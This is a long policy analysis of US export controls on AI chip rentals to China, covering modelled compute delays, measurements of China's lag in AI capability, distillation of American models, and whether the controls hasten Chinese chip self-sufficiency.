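Each additional 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops adds a bit more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk's title puts the overall delay at six months, which at that rate would require stopping somewhat more than half of the rented compute.

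A rough check gives a similar answer. Suppose China's compute doubles every year and a rule removes a third of it. China then needs about seven months of growth to get back to where it was:

12 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.67) ≈ 7 months

ChinaTalk's rate implies more than ten months if the rule stopped all renting. The difference makes sense if rentals would otherwise have become a larger share of China's compute by 2028. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress also forecast that rentals would grow faster than China's other sources of compute.

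The share of rentals that the rule stops is the largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's model and explains about half the spread in its results. It depends on how much of the rented compute the rule covers, how many licenses BIS approves and how much compute Chinese companies still obtain illegally. ChinaTalk believes the rule legally covers nearly all the rented clusters that ChinaTalk can identify. The table shows the delay for some hypothetical shares, assuming it shrinks by 1.1 months for every 10-point drop in the share stopped.

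| Share of rentals covered | Share of those licensed | Leakage from the rest | Rentals stopped | Delay by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 10% | 77% | 8.5 months |
| 95% | 25% | 25% | 53% | 6 months |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 28% | 3 months |

The last row could happen if BIS interpreted the exception for recommender systems generously. All of these delays are in compute. The delay in what Chinese models can do would probably be shorter, since Chinese developers can learn from American models that are already public. They would still need chips to serve large numbers of users, and the threshold is low enough to affect that too.

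### The first effects

Some deals fell through before BIS issued the rule. In early November, Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns. If the chips were B300s, they would have provided about 340,000 H100e, more than a quarter of all the computing power Chinese companies were renting.

The day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of the Dubai data-center operator Damac pulled out of a $49 million land purchase it had announced four days earlier, losing its deposit. An unnamed person told the Wall Street Journal that Damac provides Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia chips.

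Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. Alibaba expects to train more of its Qwen models on its own chips. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are all thought to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, so the rule may hurt smaller developers such as Moonshot and MiniMax more. Those companies lose money and need to keep releasing new models to attract investors. For them, "stalling out is an existential risk," Morningstar analyst Ivan Su said in a Hindustan Times article.

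Data-center operators are looking for other customers. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company that had about $2.5 billion in hardware at the start of 2026, once courted investors by offering to connect Chinese customers with advanced chips. ByteDance is still a major customer. Aolani now wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027, and it says it welcomes the rule. Some operators had already written contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if US rules changed. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told The Wall Street Journal that only American companies could match the demand the operators are losing.

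If the rule does shift 500,000 H100e from Chinese to American customers, it would reduce China's supply and increase the US total by the same amount. Because the United States is so far ahead, nearly all the change in the ratio would come from China's loss.

Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard (2026). Host governments have good reasons to cooperate, because BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and that the United States could respond by restricting imports or adding companies to the Entity List. But these governments also stand to lose revenue, and Tan expects them to resent American rules for data centers on their own soil. If compliance becomes too expensive, some operators might switch to Chinese chips, although China has few to export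 for now.

### Where the rule could fail

The rule doesn't cover data centers inside the United States. A Chinese company that loses access to chips in Johor could try to rent in Virginia, where the supply is far larger. ChinaTalk expects the US government to address this, but Tan's account of BIS's authority suggests that doing so might take an act of Congress. Chinese developers would also risk American surveillance, because US law allows intelligence agencies to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. This access to information is one argument for letting some Chinese companies keep renting from those providers.

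The exception for recommender systems could matter even more, because ByteDance and Alibaba use these systems heavily and also develop advanced AI models. The same chips can do both jobs, so an inspector who sees only the hardware can't tell which one a customer is using them for. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations warned on a ChinaTalk podcast that interpreting the exception broadly would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through." A US official told The Wall Street Journal, in the article republished by Mint, that applicants must show that a data center does only commercial work that does not threaten national security.

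Intermediaries are another way around the rule. Guo Shan, of the consultancy Hutong Research, thinks middlemen may lease chips for Chinese companies in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The data-center rule applies in both countries, but a supplier has to discover who the real customer is, which can be difficult, as Megaspeed's hidden ownership shows. People in the industry say some smaller operators with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China. Those chips would then be a permanent part of China's stock, rather than a rental the United States could later cut off.

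The United States had only eight export-control officers stationed abroad in 2025, including one for Southeast Asia. It plans to have 20 worldwide by the end of 2026, with new posts in Malaysia and Thailand, and perhaps 65 a year later if Congress pays for them. Because three Johor sites hold most of the known rented compute, a small team could monitor much of it. Finding dozens of smaller clusters in other countries would be much harder.

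The Commerce Department must now decide which of the data centers serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent will get licenses, but its officials may not want to enforce the rule strictly. BIS is part of Commerce, yet it announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that McGuire called this unprecedented and took it as proof that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also accused Commerce of blocking action for months. President Trump then helped Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for looser controls, return as Nvidia's chief executive. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, thinks even half-hearted enforcement would make a substantial difference.

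## Does more computing power give the United States a lasting lead in AI?

More compute has kept American developers ahead, but only by months. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six or seven months earlier. IFP thinks the compute advantage alone would produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers cut that lead in half by training on the outputs of American models. The observed gap fits that explanation, but it also fits a smaller compute advantage and much less copying.

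### How researchers measure the lag

Many estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests of math, coding, science and other skills) into one number. A single benchmark can't compare models released years apart, because the early ones fail nearly every question and the later ones answer nearly all of them. Epoch AI instead estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark, that together come closest to reproducing the known scores:

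Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The slope describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch can compare two models tested on different sets of benchmarks, as long as enough other models were tested on some from each set. The scale is arbitrary, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

A Chinese model's lag is the time since an American model first scored as high. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level with 153.5. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and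 8 points. Epoch AI notes that 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same gap in points can therefore correspond to different numbers of months.

The estimate for any one model is also rough. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The low end would put the model about eight months behind, and the high end would put it ahead of every American model then on sale. Some of the error probably affects all recent models alike, so the lag is less uncertain than this range suggests, but averages over many models are much more reliable than single comparisons.

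Other measures mostly give similar results. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in a November 2026 Freedom Frequency essay.

Stanford University's AI Index gives a far smaller figure for the gap, 2.7% in March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), but that percentage means little. It compares ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, and those ratings have no natural zero. The best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. A 39-point lead implies that the American model would win about 56% of votes between the two. Voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini by about the same margin, so a narrow lead on Arena can hide a large difference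 in ability.

The ECI misses several things too:

- **Unreleased models:** Epoch dates models by their public release. American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead.
- **Work outside benchmarks:** A developer can train a model to do well on the kinds of questions that benchmarks ask. A joint US-UK assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the newest American models in cybersecurity, according to Heffernan.
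- **Cost and reliability:** The index gives no credit for being cheap, which is a strength of many Chinese models. It also says little about how often a model makes a serious mistake during a long task.

By late November 2026, China's lag may have been growing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. But the firm had recently changed its method in ways that lowered Chinese models' scores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

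### From 16 times the compute to 13 months

IFP's estimate depends on how quickly "effective compute" grows. This is the amount of compute that goes into a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used to train it. If Chinese developers use equally good methods but have a sixteenth of the compute, they reach a given level when their effective compute has grown 16-fold. For that to take 13 months, the yearly growth has to be:

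16^(12 ÷ 13) ≈ 13-fold

Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Multiplying the two rates gives 11- to 14-fold annual growth in effective compute, which counts both added computing power and better methods.

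Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of between five and 14 months. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, that range implies a lead of between 10 and 16 months. At either end of the range, another part of IFP's argument is weaker than the growth rate.

The 16-fold ratio matters more. ChinaTalk describes it as the ratio between the compute available to the top American companies and to the top Chinese ones, including compute rented abroad, while ServerNews describes it as a ratio of training compute. Estimates of all the compute each country can use give a ratio closer to five or seven. The table shows the lead each ratio would produce at 13-fold yearly growth, and how much of that lead Chinese developers must have recovered to be only 6.5 months behind.

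| US advantage in compute | Lead from compute alone | Recovered by other means | Equivalent increase in Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 1 month | 1.25 times |
| 7 times | 9 months | 2.6 months | 1.75 times |
| 10 times | 11 months | 4.3 months | 2.5 times |
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 4 times |

If the United States has five times as much computing power as China, that gap explains nearly all of China's lag in AI and leaves almost nothing for copying to explain. Copying matters much more if the ratio is 16 to one, when it is worth as much as quadrupling China's chips, which is how 80,000 Hours describes IFP's result.

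Data on individual models supports the higher ratio. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train and that Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's best model of late 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24, a ratio of 16. But Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. In Epoch's data, xAI's Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored lower, so compute alone doesn't determine a model's ability.

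The calculation also assumes that both countries' methods are equally good. If American developers have better methods that they keep secret, the lead from compute and methods together should exceed 13 months, and copying must explain more missing months. It must explain fewer if Chinese developers are more efficient. IFP attributed the missing months to copying partly because of evidence on how much copying can improve a model, but that evidence is thin.

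### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions or tasks, records its answers and, if possible, its reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Distilling a competitor's model can save a lot of compute. American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, so most of the work goes into failed attempts. A company that distills the finished model gets the solutions without using compute on the failures. The competitor's chips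 also generate the training data, as CNAS (2026) points out, which leaves the copying company's own chips free for other work.

Most of the public evidence on how well distillation works comes from DeepSeek, which trained several small models on 800,000 examples from its R1 model. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% on a math benchmark, compared with 97% for R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time. On a set of difficult science questions, the small model scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1. Distillation seems to transfer narrow skills much more easily than broad knowledge.

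Epoch AI concludes that distillation could make a developer's compute several times more effective across a broad range of tasks, but probably not ten times. IFP's fourfold estimate is within that range, but the two estimates are not fully independent because both rely on the R1 experiments. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the lag could almost double without distillation.

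American companies say Chinese developers have distilled their models on a large scale without permission. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It attributed 151 million of these to Alibaba, mainly for software engineering and long tasks. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to part of an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

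The Chinese government has rejected these accusations, and its embassy called the ones against Moonshot "entirely unfounded". Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence of deliberate copying because text from those chatbots is now all over the internet. Anthropic's records of account activity are better evidence, but they come from a competitor and don't show how much the data improved any model.

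Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the House Select Committee on the CCP that distillation campaigns are serious but "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. He pointed to research by Chinese companies that American researchers recognize as original.

A better test may come soon, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block large-scale collection of their outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers obtain by 90–99%. If the defenses keep working, the lag should grow toward 13 months as Chinese companies release new models if IFP is right, but hardly change if copying shortened it by only a month or two.

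The defenses against distillation may not work. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers. A developer can also train a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. In coding, much of what a model does remains visible because it edits files and runs tests on the customer's computer. The November 2026 limits on renting chips abroad will also make the defenses' effect harder to measure, since they could slow the same companies at the same time. Chan told VOA that distillation defenses would affect intermediate releases first, while the rental limits would mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

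### Other advantages of following

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and so faces less wind. Developers can "draft" in this way through distillation or by using methods that others have already shown to work. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less compute. They knew the idea worked and could skip many of the failed experiments.

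Reaching a given level of AI capability also takes less compute and money over time. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, a developer that reaches GPT-5's level eight months late needs half as much. The makers of specialized datasets and simulated reinforcement learning tasks first sell them to the leading American companies at high prices, and often sell them more widely for much less a few months later.

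Chinese companies also save effort by learning from each other, because most of them publish the weights of their best models. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports claims from people in the Chinese industry that Kimi 2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5 were based on DeepSeek's designs. One said that a company could spend months on experiments and still get worse results than if it had waited for DeepSeek's next release. AI Proem had not verified these claims. If they are right, comparing one American company's compute with one Chinese company's overstates the Chinese company's disadvantage, because it can use research done by other Chinese companies.

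Chinese developers have found ways to work more efficiently, such as DeepSeek's methods for using less memory and simplifying reinforcement learning. Many people credit the shortage of chips, but Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute find such improvements faster than those with a lot. Testing an idea takes compute, and some of the most important methods save more when models are larger. American companies can also read Chinese papers and adopt what works. They pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs.

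Copying American models can keep a Chinese company close behind, but it can't put the company ahead, because copying always takes time. Even if the company understood a new American model on the day it came out, it might need three months to train its own, and American developers would keep improving theirs during those months.

### Where compute still matters

Chinese companies often lack the chips to serve everyone who wants to use their models. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity and paused new subscriptions while it added more, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. When companies lose customers this way, they also have less revenue to buy or rent more chips.

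Experiments take more compute than final training runs. Epoch found this at MiniMax and Zhipu as well as at the American companies, which suggests that copying has not removed the need for research. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as those two companies combined. Distillation also cannot entirely replace reinforcement learning. A model typically also has to learn from its own trial and error to perform well in a wide range of situations, which requires many chips.

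The compute advantage could matter much more if AI takes over a large part of AI research. A company with 16 times the chips can run 16 times as many equally capable AI agents on research. It can also run them on its best model before anyone else has access to it. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the effect on research as perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The effect could then widen China's lag even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

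In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the gaps in the export controls and stopped distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both policies. IFP's estimate of the lead without distillation is at the lower end of that range. The upper end probably requires either a much larger ratio of American to Chinese computing power or AI that mainly speeds up American research. The AI Futures Project also expects the United States to win if AI greatly speeds up research in the next few years. It agrees that China would be in a strong position if this happened in the 2030s, because China would have had time to build more chip factories.

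If both countries' compute grows at the same rate, China's lag should stay about the same. The United States therefore needs a lasting compute advantage to keep its lead, and a growing one to extend it. Months are also a poor measure of the lead when the pace of progress changes. If effective compute grew 100-fold a year, a 16-fold advantage would give a lead of only seven months, but models would improve as much in those seven months as they now do in 13.

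### Does being first matter?

*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the United States is competing for the wrong thing, because no level of AI capability gives a country a decisive or permanent advantage and the economic benefits go to whichever country spreads AI through its economy first. It notes that China installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots and that Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 700 million downloads.

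This is close to the Chinese government's own approach. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that officials in Beijing focus on economic and industrial uses rather than a race to build human-level AI. By 2030 they want AI to be a $100 billion industry that adds more than $1 trillion in value to other industries. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on frontier capability and China on adoption and the use of AI in physical systems.

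For uses such as finding faulty parts in a factory, a cheap model that is six months behind the world's best may be just as good. But adoption doesn't end China's shortage of compute, because every user and every factory needs chips to run models. Some of the usual evidence for Chinese success is weak. Downloads don't show that anyone uses a model, and robots on an assembly line may involve little AI. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that many such claims treat ambitions as achievements. The Cipher Brief's estimate of the American lead, two to three months, is also well below most others.

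Being first matters more where one side can use a new capability against the other. An AI model that finds unknown flaws in software gives its owner a head start in fixing them at home and exploiting them abroad. A six-month lead is enough time to repair many important systems, but not all. Once China has an equally good model, the United States no longer has the advantage, though it keeps whatever it gained in the meantime.

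A lead could also give American developers time to make AI safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so they should make their lead as large as possible. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer.

By IFP's reasoning, slowing down would reduce the American lead less than many people assume. If American developers gave up half their compute, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold, which would shorten the lead by only about three months. Holding back new models for safety tests would also leave Chinese developers with less to copy. But the effect of a slowdown depends on how much of China's progress comes from the United States. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) therefore separates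 what Chinese developers achieve on their own from what they get through American chips and models. If copying moves them ahead by only a month, as the five-to-one ratio implies, they would keep advancing at nearly the same rate during an American slowdown, and a lead of six or seven months would soon disappear.

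## Do the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency?

The controls probably speed up China's move to its own chips, but nobody can measure by how much. They have helped Chinese chipmakers take over most of the legal market in China, and they give developers a strong reason to make Huawei's chips work. However, those chipmakers are short of chipmaking machines and memory, and having more customers doesn't fix that. The Chinese government was already paying for self-sufficiency years before the United States restricted AI chips.

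### The objection

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued for years that the controls backfire. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad," he said on an earnings call in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). In May 2025 he told reporters that the controls "were a failure", China Digital Times reports. In remarks prepared for Congress on December 1, 2026, and quoted in IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*, Huang warned that the United States could lose AI infrastructure to China as it had lost 5G, the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a leader. He argued that restrictions give Huawei a protected home market from which to expand abroad. The comparison is weak, because Huawei became a leader in 5G while it could still buy American chips.

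Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. Huang told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China as US export controls*, 2026). In August 2025 he valued that market at $50 billion and said it was growing by about half each year (Geopolitechs, *Huawei Executive*). Christophe Fouquet, who runs the Dutch lithography company ASML, also has a commercial interest. He told Semafor that controls should not "invite that country to basically double down or triple down on development" (quoted in Counterspin, *Lies, Damn lies, and So Long and Thanks for all the Sanctions*).

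Researchers who don't sell chips have made the same argument. The Brookings Institution commentary *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) concluded that denying China American chips would push it to develop its own more effectively. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, seems to agree. He asked The New York Times to "pass on our thanks" to President Trump, whose first administration cut Huawei off from American technology (Stan, *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump*, 2026). But Huawei would benefit if Americans thought sanctions were pointless.

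The argument that the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency has several steps. Without Nvidia, Chinese companies have to buy from Huawei and its domestic rivals, even if the chips are worse. These chipmakers spend the revenue on research and factories. Demanding customers such as DeepSeek find the faults and write the missing software, which makes the next chip easier to sell. Companies that would have preferred Nvidia no longer have a reason to resist the government's push for domestic chips. Eventually China can supply itself and compete abroad, and the United States can no longer use access to its chips as leverage. If every step holds, the controls preserve the US lead for now but leave the United States with a stronger rival later.

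### Lost imports and guaranteed orders

The first steps toward self-sufficiency have largely happened. Chinese companies bought about 4 million AI chips in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia and 812,000 from Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese designers to take nearly 90% of the market for high-end AI chips in 2026, up from 45% in 2025. The bank UBS puts their 2025 share at 40% and expects it to reach nearly 90% only in 2028, Hindustan Times reports.

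Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. It based the forecast on orders already received from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware. The price of its Ascend 950PR reportedly rose by about 20% after DeepSeek released V4, a model optimized for Huawei's chips.

The US controls did not produce all of this demand. In December 2025, TrendForce forecast a domestic share of about 50% for 2026. The forecast rose to nearly 90% after the United States loosened its policy and licensed H200s, and TrendForce pointed to the Chinese government's promotion of domestic chips. If American restrictions were the main cause of the demand, the forecast should have fallen.

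### How a 90% share can go with a wider gap

Chinese chip designers' market share can rise because they sell more or because their competitors sell less. TrendForce expects shipments of Chinese-designed chips to grow by about 83% in 2026, which is too little to double their share unless the whole market shrinks.

The example below uses TrendForce's percentages. It assumes that China starts with 1 million H100e of new chips a year and the United States with 10 million, and that American supply doubles.

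| New compute | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 450,000 H100e | 823,500 H100e |
| Imported chips | 550,000 H100e | 91,500 H100e |
| China's total | 1,000,000 H100e | 915,000 H100e |
| Chinese-made share | 45% | 90% |
| US total | 10 million H100e | 20 million H100e |
| US lead in new compute | 10 to 1 | 22 to 1 |

A country can become more self-sufficient while falling further behind. Chinese chipmakers nearly double their output and take over the market, but the US lead more than doubles. If imports had stayed at 550,000 H100e, the Chinese-made share would have been only 60% in the second year, and the US lead about 15 to one.

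Chinese designers supplied about 1.6 million chips in 2025, based on reported sales. An 83% increase would raise their supply to 3 million. If that were 90% of the market, the total market would be about 3.3 million chips, down from 4 million. Keeping the market at 4 million would have required 3.6 million domestic chips at that share, more than twice as many as in 2025.

However, the number of chips is only a rough guide to compute. Many of the Nvidia chips sold in China in 2025 were H20s, which have less than a third of an Ascend 950's processing speed. So China's legal supply of new compute may have grown in 2026 even if the country bought fewer chips. Market-share forecasts also mostly leave out smuggled and rented chips, so domestic designers can have 90% of legal sales while American-designed chips still provide most of the compute that Chinese developers use.

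### Do more orders lead to better chips?

Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, $4.5 billion more than in 2025. Nvidia earns that much from data centers in about ten days. The extra revenue helps Huawei, but the company was not short of research money before. It spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development, according to Stan, and its AI chip revenue would cover less than half of that even if the chips cost nothing to make.

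Chinese chipmakers already have more orders than they can fill. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the newest chips (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from*). The November 2026 rule on foreign chip factories could lengthen those waits if it leads ByteDance and Baidu to turn to SMIC. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause chip shipments to both companies, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites.

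Higher prices and guaranteed demand encourage SMIC to expand. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC aims to raise its most advanced production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. That plan requires machines that China can't yet make well. In 2024 and 2025 China imported about 90 immersion lithography systems a year, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of them, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. These machines print through a thin layer of water and are a generation older than the extreme-ultraviolet machines that China cannot buy. If imports continue at that rate, ChinaTalk warns, China could approach or even match American AI chipmaking within a decade.

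Money speeds up Chinese chipmaking mainly when chipmakers can spend it on foreign equipment. Without that equipment, Chinese toolmakers would have to develop replacements, and lithography machines are probably the hardest to replace. China is at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times.

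This difference between chips and machines divides critics of the controls. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) that broad chip bans are hastening China's rise, yet it supports the allied restrictions on advanced chipmaking machines. These positions are consistent because Huawei gains customers almost at once when Nvidia's chips are blocked, while the Chinese toolmakers that gain customers when lithography machines are blocked may need many years to build anything comparable. But Fouquet's warning applies to machines too. ASML's near-monopoly in China lasted almost 30 years partly because Chinese customers trusted that they could keep buying.

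### Software and skilled customers

The objection is more convincing for software, because engineers can improve it without new factories. DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to V4 so that Huawei could prepare its chips for the model. Tom's Hardware reports one estimate that Huawei's CANN software now has more than 4 million developers. In 2025 Huawei said that the number of customers using Ascend chips through its cloud service had risen from 321 to 1,714 in a year.

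DeepSeek has begun training V5 on Ascend chips, people familiar with the work told The Wall Street Journal. If the training succeeds, other developers can reuse some of the methods. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that an industry of software, networking and model companies is forming around Chinese hardware. Those companies would have less reason to return to Nvidia even if the United States lifted every restriction.

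Chinese developers may still not be strongly committed to Chinese chips. The consultant Paul Triolo told NPR that they still say they prefer Nvidia (Pak 2026, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). DeepSeek also published V4 in standard formats that work with software for Nvidia's chips. But better Chinese software makes Ascend chips more useful, even to developers who would rather use Nvidia's.

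### What China was doing before the controls

The Chinese government set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014, with about $22 billion. A second followed in 2019 with $29 billion and a third in 2024 with $47.5 billion, according to Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?*. A further package could reach $70 billion. Including subsidies and other support, China spent an estimated $142 billion on its chip industry from 2014 to 2023, more than three times as much as the United States.

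Defence24 treats these sums as evidence that the controls provoked China, but the first fund came eight years before the United States restricted AI chips. The later funds fit the argument better. The second fund was about a third larger than the first. The third fund was announced after the 2022 controls and was almost two-thirds larger than the second. Some of that increase may reflect the rising cost of chip factories.

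Even 2014 does not show China before controls, because American officials had already tried in the early 2000s to limit its access to powerful computer processors and talked of keeping it "two generations behind". According to *The End of Export Controls*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, one result was that China tried harder to build its own chip industry.

Another CSIS report questions the assumption that Chinese strategy depends mainly on what the United States does. If the United States sold China advanced nuclear submarines, the report argues, American companies would profit at first, but China would copy the technology as quickly as it could (described in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher*, 2024). The comparison fits AI chips less well, since a buyer can't learn how to manufacture an Nvidia chip just by owning one. But it still illustrates how a government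 can buy a foreign product while developing a replacement.

Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, also expects China to develop its own chip industry whether or not it can buy American chips. "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips," he wrote in January 2026. He thinks selling China chips only helps it during the many years it will take to build that industry.

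The Chinese government's refusal of most licensed H200s supports this view. But Jordamøn (2026), in *Two Can Play at That Game*, argues that China refused them because the United States had banned, approved and re-banned chips so often that Chinese planners learned not to rely on them. By the time the H200 was on offer, Shanghai and other cities had begun to require state-owned data centers to buy more than half their chips from domestic suppliers. If Jordamøn is right, the controls made China less willing to rely on American chips, and lifting them would not reverse that.

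Both explanations weaken the case for selling chips now, because China's government is unlikely to let its companies depend on American chips again. They differ on what the United States lost by imposing controls in 2022. If China's government would eventually have forced companies to switch to Chinese chips anyway, the United States lost only a few more years of sales. Otherwise, the controls may have ended a dependence that could have lasted.

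### What would have happened without controls?

Huawei is the closest thing to a test case. The first Trump administration cut it off from American technology in 2019. In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC. Brookings' *Ball game's over* treats this as a full recovery, with a phone that could compete with American ones. But the recovery took four years, and Apple released a phone with a 3-nanometer processor at about the same time.

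*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of what Cold War export controls can teach about China, collects early descriptions of Huawei as "crippled" and "decimated" by sanctions. Those descriptions proved premature, and in a few years Huang's judgment that the controls have failed could look premature too.

Without controls, Nvidia would have sold many more chips in China, and Huawei would have had fewer customers. But Huawei could have kept using TSMC's factories and buying the best Korean memory, so its chips might be better than they are now, even with a smaller market. People who argue that controls speed up China's self-sufficiency often count the customers Huawei would have lost without them, but not the suppliers it would have kept.

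The research firm Rhodium Group has modeled two American policies through 2030. Under the looser one, Chinese companies can rent American compute through large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the United States enforces its limits on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. The table, from Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), gives the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese companies.

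| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Stricter | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium did not test whether the policy changes how fast Chinese production grows, but its figures can be used to do so. Suppose Huang is entirely right, so that strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly and loose ones keep it slow. The US lead in 2030 would then be five to one under either policy. Under strict controls, the United States would have a much larger lead in 2027, but China would enter the 2030s with a stronger chip industry. If policy has no effect on Chinese production, strict controls give the larger lead whether that production grows quickly or slowly.

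### Controls that work for a time

Many analysts expect the controls to work for some years and then become less effective. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that the controls can delay China but not secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with investment in American innovation. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks tighter controls could speed up China's progress by making its technology companies take chip development more seriously. But she told The Wall Street Journal, "It is going to take a while."

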